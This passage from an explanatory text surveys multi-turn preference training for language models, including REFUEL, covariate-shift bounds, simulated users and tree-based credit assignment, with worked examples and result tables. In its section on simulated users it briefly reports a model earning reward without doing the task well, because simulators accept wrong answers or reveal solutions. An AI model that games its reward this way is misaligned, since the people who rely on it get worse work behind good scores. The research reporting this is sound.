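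This makes totals along a thread unreliable. Suppose a reward model gives A, E and H scores of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.5, and gives B and J scores of 0.4 and 1.0. The thread A–E–H totals 3.7 and B–J totals 1.4. Subtracting 3 from the scores of E, F and G leaves the fit on all 11 pairs unchanged but reduces the first total to 0.7, so B–J now has the higher total. Averages per turn have the same problem, since the average for A–E–H falls from 1.23 to 0.23 while the average for B–J stays at 0.70.

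The constants have no effect if a model only uses the scores to choose among siblings, but they matter when training maximises the sum of scores over a conversation. Adding 10 to the scores of E, F and G would then reward the model for reaching their prefix, and therefore for writing A, although no annotator had expressed that preference.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the related mistake of treating a learned advantage as an ordinary reward and planning ahead to maximise its sum. If people judge by regret, the learned score is the *optimal advantage*, $Q^*(x,y) - V^*(x)$, which already accounts for the future, so it is correct to choose the reply with the highest advantage at each prefix.

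A reward model may carry over what it learns from one prefix to another, but *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. A dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing a poem with code. The same could apply to comparing a first answer with a correction three turns later.

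A penalty on the scores can remove the ambiguity without adding any evidence. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) needed one because it combined several reward models, and the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own constants. It adds this term to the loss for each pair, with a small positive weight $\eta$:

$$
\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2.
$$

The term pushes the two scores toward opposite values, such as 0.4 and −0.4. That gives the models a common convention, but two excellent replies would get the same scores as two poor ones separated by the same gap. OpenAssistant's optional penalty, which Kilcher and colleagues included to stop scores from diverging, has a similar limitation.

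To learn the constants, a developer needs evidence that relates replies to different prefixes. Possible sources include OpenAssistant's separate quality ratings, Sparrow's option to mark every reply as bad, comparisons between replies to different prompts, and judgements of whole conversations.

### Other differences between siblings

A shared prefix controls for the conversation history, but sibling replies can still differ in many ways. Different volunteers usually wrote the siblings in an OpenAssistant tree, and Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of very active users contributed a large share of the data. If E's author knows the subject and writes clearly while F's author does neither, we can't tell from E's win which difference mattered.

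Length has the same problem. The guidelines ruled out ranking by length but also required volunteers to penalise replies that bury the requested information in unnecessary detail, so a preference for the shorter reply could reflect either a useful judgement or a habit.

A good statistical fit would not reveal such a habit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry scores can exactly represent a set of preferences if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. A consistent taste for concise answers or familiar formats can meet that condition. Suppose E would score 0.3 higher than F on reflection, but a hurried annotator adds 0.5 to F for its familiar format. F then wins by 0.2, and the scores fit this preference perfectly.

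To measure the effect of one feature, a developer could make two versions of the same reply. For example, adding a clarifying question to a copy of A would create a pair with the same author, facts and style. Rankings of ordinary siblings only show which complete reply people preferred.

If conversations continue only from preferred replies, an average effect estimated from those histories may not apply after a poor reply. Continuing this way doesn't bias the comparison between E and F, since both follow A.

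A single follow-up per reply also can't separate the effect of reply A from luck in how the user responded, because continuation value is an average over possible users. E may be the best response to the message the user actually sent, but F might have been best if the user had asked something else.

### How REFUEL compares two futures

REFUEL, short for *regressing the relative future*, estimates differences in continuation value by continuing both siblings. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, start with a prefix $x$ and sample two replies, $y$ and $y'$, from the current model $\pi_t$. The same model then continues each branch to the end in a separate conversation with the user, and a reward model scores the two complete conversations as $R$ and $R'$. Each score has the continuation value of its reply as its average, so

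$$
\mathbb{E}\big[R - R' \mid x, y, y'\big] = Q^{\pi_t}(x,y) - Q^{\pi_t}(x,y').
$$

The difference between the final rewards is thus an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that its average is correct even though it may be far off in any one case. This holds if the same policy continues both branches and the same kind of user responds in both. If a skilled volunteer continued A and a careless one continued B, the difference would include the gap in their skill. Whether the branches are continued independently mainly affects the amount of noise, since the average difference is the same either way.

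The earlier turns had the same opportunity to contribute to the final reward in both branches, so REFUEL doesn't need the constant for each prefix.

To turn the estimate into a loss, Gao and colleagues look for a new model with a high average continuation value that stays close to the current one. As in DPO, the normalising term cancels between siblings. Write $\Delta_t(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$ for the change in a reply's log-probability since the start of the round. The loss is

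$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFUEL}} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\big[\Delta_t(y) - \Delta_t(y')\big] - \big(R - R'\big)\right)^2.
$$

$\eta$ sets how far the model may move, so $1/\eta$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. The bracket has the same form as DPO's, but the target is now a number, the difference in reward between the two conversations. In the earlier DPO example, the changes for E and F were +2 and −3, which gave a difference of 0.5 with $\beta$ at 0.1. If E's conversation ended with a reward only 0.2 higher than F's, the REFUEL loss would be 0.09 and training would shrink the difference, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

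The squared loss also handles random variation in outcomes. Predicting the average of the target minimizes this loss, so with enough data the model approaches the difference in continuation values even though it is trained only on individual outcomes.

Each training example takes four steps:

1. Draw an opening prompt, a conversation length from one to five turns, and a turn within that length.
2. Let the current model and a simulated user hold the whole conversation.
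3. Return to the chosen turn, sample a new reply, and continue to the same length.
4. Score both conversations and add the pair to the training data.

Gao and colleagues draw the conversation length and the turn uniformly, but earlier turns are compared more often because every conversation has a first turn and only a fifth have a fifth turn. Under this rule, about 46% of the comparisons are at the first turn and 4% at the fifth.

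Choosing one turn per conversation reduces the number of rollouts needed. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support, notes that the number of rollouts needed to compare matched histories at every turn grows exponentially with depth. With two replies at each of five turns, a full tree has 32 endings, while REFUEL needs two per comparison.

Differences in value can also be easier to learn than the values themselves. Gao and colleagues give an example in which two replies both have a value of 1, and a linear predictor's outputs for them are always negatives of each other. The predictor can't output 1 for both, but it can exactly predict their difference of 0.

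### REFUEL's guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be a model's average final reward, $H$ the number of turns, and $\varepsilon$ the average squared error with which training fits the differences in continuation value. Gao and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the best of the trained models $\pi_t$ satisfies

$$
\max_t J(\pi_t) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - c\,H\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon\, C_y\, C_s}\right),
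$$

where $\pi^*$ is any model that the training data covers. The coverage number $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ reaches a prefix and how often the model in training reaches it. $C_y$ is the corresponding ratio for replies. The number $c$ collects the constant factors.

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term, but the second term depends on the quality of the fit and doesn't shrink with more rounds. If $\pi^*$ relies on replies that the model in training never tries, the coverage numbers are infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, so REFUEL may not find the best possible strategy. The proof also starts from a model that chooses replies uniformly at random, while the main experiment starts from a chat model and runs for two rounds. The theorem is more useful for explaining why the method can work than for predicting how well a particular run will do.

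### Covariate shift

A comparison that is correct at its own prefix can still be of limited use, because the trained model may rarely reach that prefix. Machine learning researchers call this mismatch between training inputs and deployment inputs *covariate shift*. In an OpenAssistant tree, volunteers wrote the reply that comes before E and F, but a deployed model has to continue from its own first reply, including any mistakes in it.

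Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a bound on the consequences. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the policy that produced the data, and let $\varepsilon_i$ measure how much the new model's choice of reply differs from it at turn $i$, counting from zero and using the histories in the data. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn, then

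$$
\big|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{data}})\big| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\varepsilon_i.
$$

A change at the first turn counts $H$ times because it can affect every later turn. If the difference is $\varepsilon$ at each turn, the sum is $15\varepsilon$ for five turns and $55\varepsilon$ for ten, so it grows roughly quadratically. Small differences on old histories therefore still allow a large change in complete conversations. The bound limits improvements as well as declines, so it doesn't prove that training on those histories fails.

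REFUEL reduces this mismatch by using the latest model to generate the prefixes for each round of training, although the user turns in those prefixes also come from a model.

### Win rates by turn

Gao and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-it and used opening prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset with many reasoning tasks. They had the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-it simulate the user, instructing it to justify the next question in a sentence before asking it. An existing reward model scored the complete conversations.

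The main baselines were DPO and REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same squared loss as REFUEL. The table gives the percentage of 500 test conversations in which GPT-4, judging after each turn, preferred the trained model to the starting model. "Dataset" means the prefixes came from existing conversations, and "own" means the model in training produced them with the simulated user. Methods that trained on any turn continued both replies to the end of the conversation.

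| Method | Prefixes | Turn trained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Dataset | Last | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | Dataset | Any | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO | Own | Last | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Any | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
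| REBEL | Own | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, round 2 | Own | Any | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

REFUEL and REBEL share a loss, so the last four rows show the effects of changing the prefixes and the turns trained on. Compared with REBEL using dataset prefixes and last-turn training, either change alone raises the average by about 2.7 points, and both together raise it by 5.1. REFUEL was weaker than some of the other methods on the first turn but did best from the third turn on.

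The benefit of training on any turn is easier to interpret than the benefit of using prefixes the model generated. With prefixes from the dataset, 54% of the training conversations had one turn and only 3% had five, whereas each length made up about 20% with the model's prefixes. Some of the gain at later turns may therefore come from training on more long conversations rather than from removing covariate shift.

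With 500 conversations, a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. REFUEL's lead of 0.8 points over REBEL at turn five is too small to distinguish from noise, and its lead of 4 to 5 points at turns three and four is only modest evidence of a real difference. The 70-billion-parameter model that played the user was also tested as an assistant. It scored below REFUEL at turns four and five, with 53.0% and 55.4%, but did much better than REFUEL in the first two turns and had a higher average, 61.2%.

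In another experiment, Gao and colleagues took users' questions from existing datasets and kept them fixed whatever the assistant said. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and the best version of REBEL won 80.2%. On UltraInteract, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. Human-written questions make this test more realistic in one respect, but the simulated user never responds to a request for clarification. The test therefore can't measure the part of a reply's value that depends on how the user reacts.

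### When the simulated user is wrong

Simulated users let researchers continue both branches many times, but the resulting values apply to those users. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for simulator errors that has the same form as their bound for changes in the model, so these errors can also build up over the conversation.

Experiments on both problems used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, for maths tutoring and document editing. The editing score, BLEU, measures how much the final text overlaps with a target document.

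| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Interaction with a prompted simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Interaction with a fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Training with the prompted simulator improved maths but made editing worse than no training. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to simulated users that accept wrong answers or reveal the solution, which lets the model earn rewards without doing the task well. Fine-tuning the simulator prevented the decline, but the editing score was then only 0.8 higher than with training on fixed histories, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

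The paper's goal is to match human behaviour, but its fine-tuned simulator learned from conversations that a larger model generated. The experiment shows that the choice of simulator can reverse a result, but not that either simulator gives the continuation value for real users.

### Rating a reply before or after the conversation continues

Lang and colleagues compared immediate ratings with ratings of the outcome in simulated lessons, with language models as teacher, student and judge. For two of the training methods, they sampled two teacher replies to the same history. In one, the judge rated the replies immediately, with instructions to consider their effect on the whole lesson. In the other, the judge compared the two lessons after both had continued to the end. A third method compared whole lessons that shared only their initial setting.

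Among teachers that used a learned reward, the teacher trained on outcomes did no better than the one trained on immediate ratings, winning 48.5% of their comparisons. The teacher trained on whole lessons won 60.1% of comparisons with the teacher trained on immediate ratings and 59.2% with the one trained on outcomes.

Lang and colleagues suggest three reasons why the sibling methods did worse. The effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to capture, so the reward models may be inaccurate. Estimates of continuation value also go out of date as the teacher's later behaviour changes, a problem that REFUEL reduces by collecting new conversations each round. Finally, sibling comparisons don't show how one path through a lesson compares with a completely different path.

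The last reason is the problem of the missing constants again. It is less convincing with a fixed final reward, because REFUEL's guarantee requires only differences at shared prefixes. It matters more in the team's preference-based method, which scores a conversation by its chance of beating other conversations, including ones that don't share its prefix.

### The noise in one pair of rollouts

A single continuation is also a noisy measure of a reply. In the earlier example, 60% of conversations succeed after B and 50% after A. Suppose a developer runs one independent rollout from each reply and records only success or failure:

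| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Both fail | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Only B succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Only A succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

Half of the results are ties. B wins 30% of the time, so the order is right in only 60% of the results that aren't ties. A developer who turned those results into preference pairs would mislabel two out of five.

More rollouts reduce the noise slowly. With $n$ rollouts per reply, the standard error of the estimated difference is

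$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}.
$$

| Rollouts per reply | Standard error | Chance of the right order, with ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.22 | about 67% |
| 50 | 0.10 | about 84% |
| 196 | 0.05 | about 98% |

Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.05, half its true value, takes 196 rollouts per reply, or 392 for the pair. All 11 replies in the example tree would take 2,156 rollouts. If the true difference were 0.05 instead of 0.1, reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about four times as many.

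REFUEL can use one rollout per reply because it trains a model on about 64,000 pairs instead of estimating each pair separately. Chance results can average out across prefixes that the model treats as similar, but only to the extent that what it learns at one prefix applies to the others.

A developer who wants only an average effect doesn't need many rollouts at any one prefix. Suppose the developer takes 400 different prefixes and, at each one, runs one rollout after a clarifying question and one after a direct answer. The difference in success at each prefix is −1, 0 or 1, so the standard error of the average difference is at most 0.05. This takes 800 conversations, about twice the 392 needed to compare B with A at a single prefix. Measuring the difference separately at all 400 prefixes would take 156,800.

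## Scoring a turn by how the conversation continues

A developer can also rank sibling replies by continuing the conversation from each one and scoring the endings. REFUEL does this with one continuation per reply. Other methods branch again at later turns, so one tree provides comparisons at several depths. These methods all need a rule for converting the scores at the ends of the tree into scores for earlier replies. The experiments below use simulated users, other models or search tools in place of people, and automatic scores in place of human rankings.

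### Averaging the endings or taking the best

Suppose someone gives each of the six finished conversations below A and B in the example tree a score from 0 to 1. C and D have no continuations, so they are left out.

| First reply | Scores of the endings | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | H 1.0, I 0.2, F 0.3, G 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| B | J 0.7, K 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

Averaging puts B ahead, while taking the best ending puts A ahead. A can lead to an excellent conversation, but only if the assistant continues with E and then H.

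The average over endings estimates the continuation value, provided that later replies come from the same source as those in the tree. The best ending shows what an assistant could achieve if it always found the right continuation. That is too optimistic if the ending also depended on a lucky user message, which the assistant can't choose. In a tree with several user follow-ups to each reply, averaging over the follow-ups makes more sense, even when taking the best of the assistant's replies.

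There are two ways to average when branches have different sizes. Averaging all four endings gives A a score of 0.40. Averaging one level at a time gives E a score of 0.6 and A a score of 0.33, the average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first method counts E twice because E has two continuations. The methods agree if every reply at a given depth has the same number of continuations.

Taking the best also favours replies with more continuations. If each continuation has a 50% chance of success, a reply with four has at least one success 94% of the time, compared with 75% for a reply with two. Giving every reply the same number of continuations removes this bias, but the rule still often misses small differences. In the earlier example, 60% of conversations succeed after a clarifying question and 50% after a guess. With four continuations each, both replies have at least one success in 91% of comparisons,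 so the rule usually scores them the same.

### Keeping the successful path

JOSH, short for *juxtaposed outcomes for simulation harvesting*, is close to the best-ending rule. Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, designed it for assistants that look up and book things for a user. The goals in each conversation are specific correct calls to a database, such as a search for the right train. The method has four steps:

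1. The assistant writes two replies at each turn and a simulated user answers both. The tree doubles until it has eight open branches, after which each branch gets one reply per turn.
2. When a branch reaches a goal, the software drops the others and starts branching again from that point.
3. Once the assistant has met every goal or run out of turns, the software traces the successful path back to the start.
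4. Replies on that path become examples for supervised fine-tuning. For preference training, each one also counts as good and its sibling as bad.

A sibling reply that also led to a reward doesn't count as bad. But the search stops at the first success, so a "bad" reply may only have been slower to reach a reward, or received a less helpful answer from the simulated user.

One assistant turn may contain several messages, such as a database call followed by an answer, which makes turns awkward to pair in DPO. So Lattimer and colleagues used KTO, a loss that needs only a good or bad label for each output. They trained on 926 simulated conversations from ToolWOZ, their own benchmark of travel and restaurant requests. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B made every correct call in a test conversation after this training.

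| Training | All calls correct |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| PPO on the same scenarios | 45% |
| SFT on successful paths | 50% |
| KTO on good and bad turns | 59% |

The last two rows come from the same kind of tree, so the rejected siblings seem to have helped, although the two losses also differ in other ways. Some of the gain came from better formatting, as the share of conversations with badly formatted calls fell from 25% before training to 9% after SFT and 1% after KTO. Stronger models had less to gain. GPT-4o using its built-in function calling improved only from 83.1% to 84.0% after SFT on its own successful paths. Widening the search by raising the limit on open branches from 4 to 16 increased the trained GPT-4o mini's success rate only from 72% to 74%.

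### Looking a few messages ahead

Counselling has no correct database call to search for, so Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, scored each reply after a short look-ahead. They trained Llama-2-7B in *motivational interviewing*, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons for changing a habit. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who wanted to stop smoking or lose weight, and a separately prompted GPT-3.5 filled in questionnaires about the sessions.

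At each turn, the counsellor model writes several replies. The simulation continues each one for five messages, three from the patient and two from the counsellor, and the scorer scores the result. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a DPO pair if their scores are at least 0.1 apart. The conversation then continues from the highest-scoring reply. Baruch and colleagues ran seven rounds of data collection and training, and compared this method with a version that scored each reply immediately.

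The starting model averaged 3.45, the best model trained without look-ahead averaged 3.78, and the best one trained with it averaged 3.98. The difference between the two trained models wasn't statistically significant overall (p = 0.08). It was significant only on the questionnaire about *working alliance*, the relationship between patient and counsellor.

The results across all seven rounds are somewhat more favourable to look-ahead, which scored higher after every round, by 0.21 on average. Without look-ahead, scores peaked in the fourth round and then slipped. This suggests that the benefit wasn't just due to a lucky choice of the best round, although the seven results aren't independent because each round builds on the last.

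Each reply had only one simulated continuation, so a cooperative answer from the patient could decide which reply won. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving sibling replies equal numbers of continuations. From a chosen point in a coaching session, the coach writes three replies and the client gives three answers to each. They repeat this once from each answer, producing 81 endings, 27 for each of the coach's first three replies.

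An automatic judge scores every coach reply from 1 to 5 on encouraging talk of change, handling resistance, and empathy. For each of these, the software works up from the bottom of the tree:

$$
Q(n) = r(n) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|C(n)|}\sum_{n' \in C(n)} Q(n').
$$

Here $n$ is a message, $r(n)$ its own score (zero for client messages), $C(n)$ the set of messages that directly follow it, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an open question that scores 3 can total more than a reassuring remark that scores 4, provided better coach replies follow it. Suppose those replies average 4.5 after the question and 3 after the remark. The discount applies once for the client's answer and once for the next coach reply, so the totals are 3 + 0.81 × 4.5 = 6.6 for the question and 4 + 0.81 × 3 = 6.4 for the remark.

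Long and colleagues keep a pair for DPO only if one reply is at least as good as the other on all three measures and better on at least one, so they don't have to weigh empathy against the handling of resistance. They take pairs from the same level of a tree. At the coach's second turn, that level holds replies to nine different client messages. A developer who copies the method should pair only siblings, which answer the same client message, because DPO's normalising terms cancel for them.

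After 12 rounds of training, the coach's average score across four simulated clients rose from 2.77 to 4.24. GPT-5.5 with the judge's rubric in its prompt averaged 3.99. The judge scored individual replies, so these averages don't directly measure whether sessions ended better. The main ablation changed how the client was trained but not the look-ahead, so it's unclear how much the tree scores contributed.

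### Averaging the judge's confidence in a debate

A debate is a smaller tree with a clear ending. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of a Llama-3-8B model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the debaters' speeches and their quotations from the story.

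Each debater speaks twice. At both of one debater's turns, the software samples two speeches and continues the debate from each one to the end, which gives four endings and three sibling pairs. The score for a first speech is the judge's average confidence over its two endings, and the score for a second speech is the judge's confidence at its single ending.

As in REFUEL, the loss uses the size of the score gap as well as its direction. Arnesen and colleagues set the target probability that speech $y_1$ beats speech $y_2$ to $\sigma\big(7\,[s(y_1) - s(y_2)]\big)$, where $s$ is the average confidence. If the averages are 0.6 for $y_1$ and 0.5 for $y_2$, the target is 67%, and training stops strengthening the model's implied preference for $y_1$ once it reaches 67%. This should limit the damage from small score differences that arose by chance.

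Two other versions, which transformed the judge's confidence before using it as a reward, won 71% and 67% of debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO. Using the confidence directly did slightly better than either. Training also made the debates more informative, as the judge chose the correct answer four percentage points more often with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only supervised fine-tuning.

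### Comparing siblings at each depth

Reinforcement learning can use the scores in a tree without turning them into pairs. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Applying this to a conversation requires deciding which replies belong in the same group.

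*Conversation Forests* (Savage, 2025) scores sibling questions by the diagnoses they lead to. A doctor model asks a simulated patient four alternative opening questions, and four alternative second questions after each of those. GPT-4o reads each of the 16 finished conversations and suggests a diagnosis. Another instance of GPT-4o scores the diagnosis 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Each opening question gets the average score of the four conversations that follow from it.

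Suppose the opening questions average 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their overall average is 0.5, so their relative rewards are +0.25, 0, −0.25 and 0. A second question that earned 0.5 points gets −0.25 if it followed the first opening question and +0.25 if it followed the third, because its siblings scored higher on average after the first.

The method then normalises rewards separately at each depth. An average over the four endings varies less than a single ending, and would have half the standard deviation if the endings were independent. Without separate normalisation, the second questions could dominate training because their rewards vary more and there are four times as many of them.

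Savage compared this with *linear* training, in which the doctor model holds separate conversations that never branch. Both versions generated 20 questions per medical case. Branching produced 4 opening questions and 16 second questions, while linear training produced 10 conversations of two questions each. The table shows the percentage of available points scored on held-out cases.

| Model | Before training | Linear | Branched |
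|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 45.4 | 49.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 45.5 | 36.2 | 48.8 |

The 12.6-point gap for Ministral overstates the benefit of branching, because linear training made that model much worse than before. Compared with the untrained models, branching improved Llama by 4.1 points and Ministral by 3.3. Savage reports no margins of error for these figures.

For the same number of questions, branched training had 16 graded diagnoses per case and linear training had 10. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more outcomes rather than from comparing siblings. A fairer test would add a linear version with 16 conversations and a branched version that compares every ending with the overall average.

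The trained Llama models did ask different questions. Three medical providers rated questions from 100 test conversations and found the branched model's questions more open-ended. That model more often asked whether the patient had noticed other symptoms, while the linear model more often asked how long a symptom had lasted. When a conversation allows only two questions, a broad one may be a good way to get information from a patient model that answers everything. Savage expects branching to help more in longer interviews, but the experiment didn't test any.

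### How tree advantages relate to DPO

Comparing endings within a tree resembles training on sibling pairs. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) formalized this connection for their method, Tree-GRPO. The method trains agents that answer questions with a search engine, so each turn is a search and its results rather than an exchange with a user.

Consider one branching point, and assume that every continuation from it either wins, with reward 1, or loses, with reward 0. Let $p$ be the current model's chance of winning. A winning continuation has an advantage of $1-p$ and occurs with probability $p$. A losing one has an advantage of $-p$ and occurs with probability $1-p$. Multiplying each advantage by its probability gives the average gradient of the within-tree objective:

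$$
p(1-p)\,\big[\nabla \log p - \nabla \log(1-p)\big].
$$

*Step-level DPO*, which trains on a winning and a losing continuation from the same point, has the gradient

$$
\sigma\big(\beta \log(1-p) - \beta \log p\big)\,\big[\nabla \log p - \nabla \log(1-p)\big].
$$

The bracket is the same in both, so both methods push the model in the same direction. The weights in front differ considerably:

| Chance of winning | Within-tree weight | DPO weight with β = 1 |
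|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

DPO's training signal is strongest where the model usually loses, while the within-tree method's is strongest where wins and losses are equally likely. This is partly because the within-tree method seldom samples a win where wins are rare.

The result does not show that the two methods are equivalent in general. The DPO expression leaves out the reference model and treats all winning continuations as a single outcome. The proof also covers only one branching point, while Tree-GRPO compares each ending with the average of its whole tree. In the example tree, the six endings average 0.48. K scored 0.6, so Tree-GRPO would make it more likely, whereas comparing it with its sibling J, which scored 0.7, would make it less likely.

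Tree-GRPO adds a second advantage that compares each ending with the endings of all trees for the same question. Ji and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen2.5-3B on questions that need several searches. Because branches share their early steps, six complete attempts from a tree take about as much compute as four generated separately.

| Training at the cost of four separate attempts | Average exact-match score |
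|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 31.8 |
| Trees, compared across trees only | 33.8 |
| Trees, compared within each tree only | Training collapsed |
| Trees, both comparisons | 36.8 |

In the second row, the tree is used only to get more attempts from the same budget, which accounts for 2 of the 5 points gained. The other 3 come from adding comparisons within each tree. Those comparisons alone were too noisy to work with three endings per tree, but they did work with seven endings and twice the budget, scoring 34.6 compared with 31.4 for separate attempts.

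### Separating a turn from earlier turns and later noise

A final score combines the effect of one reply with the effects of everything before and after it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, write this as a sum. Let $R$ be the final score of one conversation and $\bar R$ the average over all conversations. $V(x)$ is the average score from prefix $x$ under the current model, and $Q(x,y)$ is the continuation value of reply $y$. Then

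$$
R - \bar R = \underbrace{R - Q(x,y)}_{\text{later noise}} + \underbrace{Q(x,y) - V(x)}_{\text{this turn's effect}} + \underbrace{V(x) - \bar R}_{\text{earlier turns}}.
$$

Suppose half of all conversations succeed, but 80% succeed from this prefix because the earlier turns went well. The model then writes a slightly poor reply, after which 70% succeed. This particular conversation does succeed, so $R$ is 1:

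| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Later noise | 1.0 − 0.7 | +0.3 |
| This turn's effect | 0.7 − 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Earlier turns | 0.8 − 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Total | 1.0 − 0.5 | +0.5 |

Giving every turn the same credit would reinforce the poor reply with a value of +0.5. Subtracting the average score of several replies the model samples for the same prefix from each reply's score cancels the part due to earlier turns, which also cancels in REFUEL.

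The noise from later turns remains because RTPO runs each sibling to the end only once. Including each sibling's own score in the average also shrinks the expected advantage. With four siblings, it is three quarters of the true advantage, with the same sign.

RTPO, short for *reverse-turn policy optimization*, also changes the order of training:

1. The current model completes one task from start to finish. Li and colleagues call this the *trunk*.
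2. The software returns to the last turn, samples several siblings there, and trains the model on their relative scores.
3. It moves back one turn and samples new siblings. The newly trained model continues each of them to the end.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the first turn.

Training the later turns first can settle the disagreement over A and B. With the original replies, A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.65, so training on the first turn would teach the model to avoid A. Suppose the model first learns to choose E and H after A, and J after B. Every conversation through A then scores 1.0 and every conversation through B scores 0.7, so averaging now ranks A above B, as the best-ending rule did.

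Li and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to the best overall strategy if, among other things, the model explores enough at each turn and its later behaviour stays fixed while it trains on earlier turns. Both conditions are hard to guarantee with a language model. The siblings start only from prefixes on the trunk, so good choices at other prefixes depend on generalisation. All turns also share one set of parameters, so training on an early turn may change later replies.

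Qwen3-8B averaged 61.7 on eight sets of maths and search questions after training with RTPO, compared with 57.7 after SeeUPO (another turn-level method) and 53.7 after GRPO. The paper's headline gains of 10.76% and 21.50% are RTPO's leads over SeeUPO and GRPO, divided by the untrained model's score of 37.0. These gains also include the effect of another change, which makes the model's input text during training match its input when it generated the replies.

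In a separate test, every method received the full history, to isolate the effect of assigning credit by turn. On four sets of maths problems, RTPO averaged 79.1%, against 78.2% for the best alternative and 74.7% for Tree-GRPO. RTPO led on three sets and trailed on the fourth. Better credit assignment may therefore explain only a small part of the main result.

*AT2PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds branches at the turns where the model was most uncertain, as measured by the *entropy* of its word choices. It then weights each reply's score by that reply's entropy when calculating the value of the turn before. In the example tree, the replies below A have values of 0.6 for E, 0.3 for F and 0.1 for G. If their entropies are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2, A's value is 0.28 instead of the ordinary average of 0.33.

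Branching at uncertain turns makes sensible use of a limited budget, since a second attempt at a nearly certain turn would probably look much like the first. Giving uncertain replies extra weight is harder to justify as a way to estimate continuation value. The model's sampling already determines how often each reply occurs, so the extra weight pulls the estimate away from the average the model would actually achieve. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the complete method improved on the strongest alternative by up to 1.84 points on average.

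### Dependence on the user, the scorer and the model

Every score in these trees depends on who continued the conversation and who judged it. Lattimer and colleagues tested the effect of the user by changing the simulated user after training. Their second simulator took suggestions from transcripts of real people with the same requests. With this simulator, the KTO-trained model made every correct call in 38% of conversations, compared with 26% for the untrained model. The models ranked in the same order as before, but the improvement from training fell from 25 points to 12.

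Long and colleagues found that the choice of simulated client also affects how long training remains useful. They trained the client alongside the coach, with the coach's preferences reversed, so that the client learned to give answers that lead to lower coaching scores. This coach scored 4.25 against a difficult client from the eighth round, compared with 3.10 for a coach trained with an unchanging client. Once the second coach had mastered its client's easy problems, its alternative replies all received similar scores, so it had little left to learn from them.

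That test favours the co-trained coach, because the difficult client came from its own training. Long and colleagues also created three clients by prompting another model. The coach beat GPT-5.5 with the rubric by 0.07 points with one of these clients and 0.09 with another, but scored slightly lower with the third.

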